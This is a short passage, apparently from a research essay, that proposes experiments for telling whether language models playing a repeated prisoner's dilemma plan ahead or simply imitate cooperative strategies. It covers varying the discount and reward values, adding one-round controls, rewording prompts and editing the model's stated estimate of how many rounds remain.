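A planner would cooperate at δ = 0.9 and defect at δ = 0.3 for either value of R, but at δ = 0.6 it would cooperate only when R is 40. A model that had only learned to defect when the future is short would switch to defection at the same δ for both values of R. A model that imitated tit-for-tat or had a general tendency to cooperate would cooperate in all six cases.

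A one-round version of the game could distinguish a model that follows known strategies from one that is nice. The first should defect, since that is the textbook advice for a single round, while the second should still cooperate. Researchers would also need to repeat every case with several differently worded prompts, keeping the numbers the same, to check whether the wording changes the model's choices.

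A model that plans ahead could still fail this test through bad arithmetic, such as Gemini's mistaken estimate of four rounds, so researchers should also ask for the model's estimate of the number of rounds. They could then directly test Payne and Alloui-Cros's claim about reasoning by changing only this number in the model's explanation, from 4 to 1.33 for example, and checking whether the model chooses a different move when it continues from the edited text.
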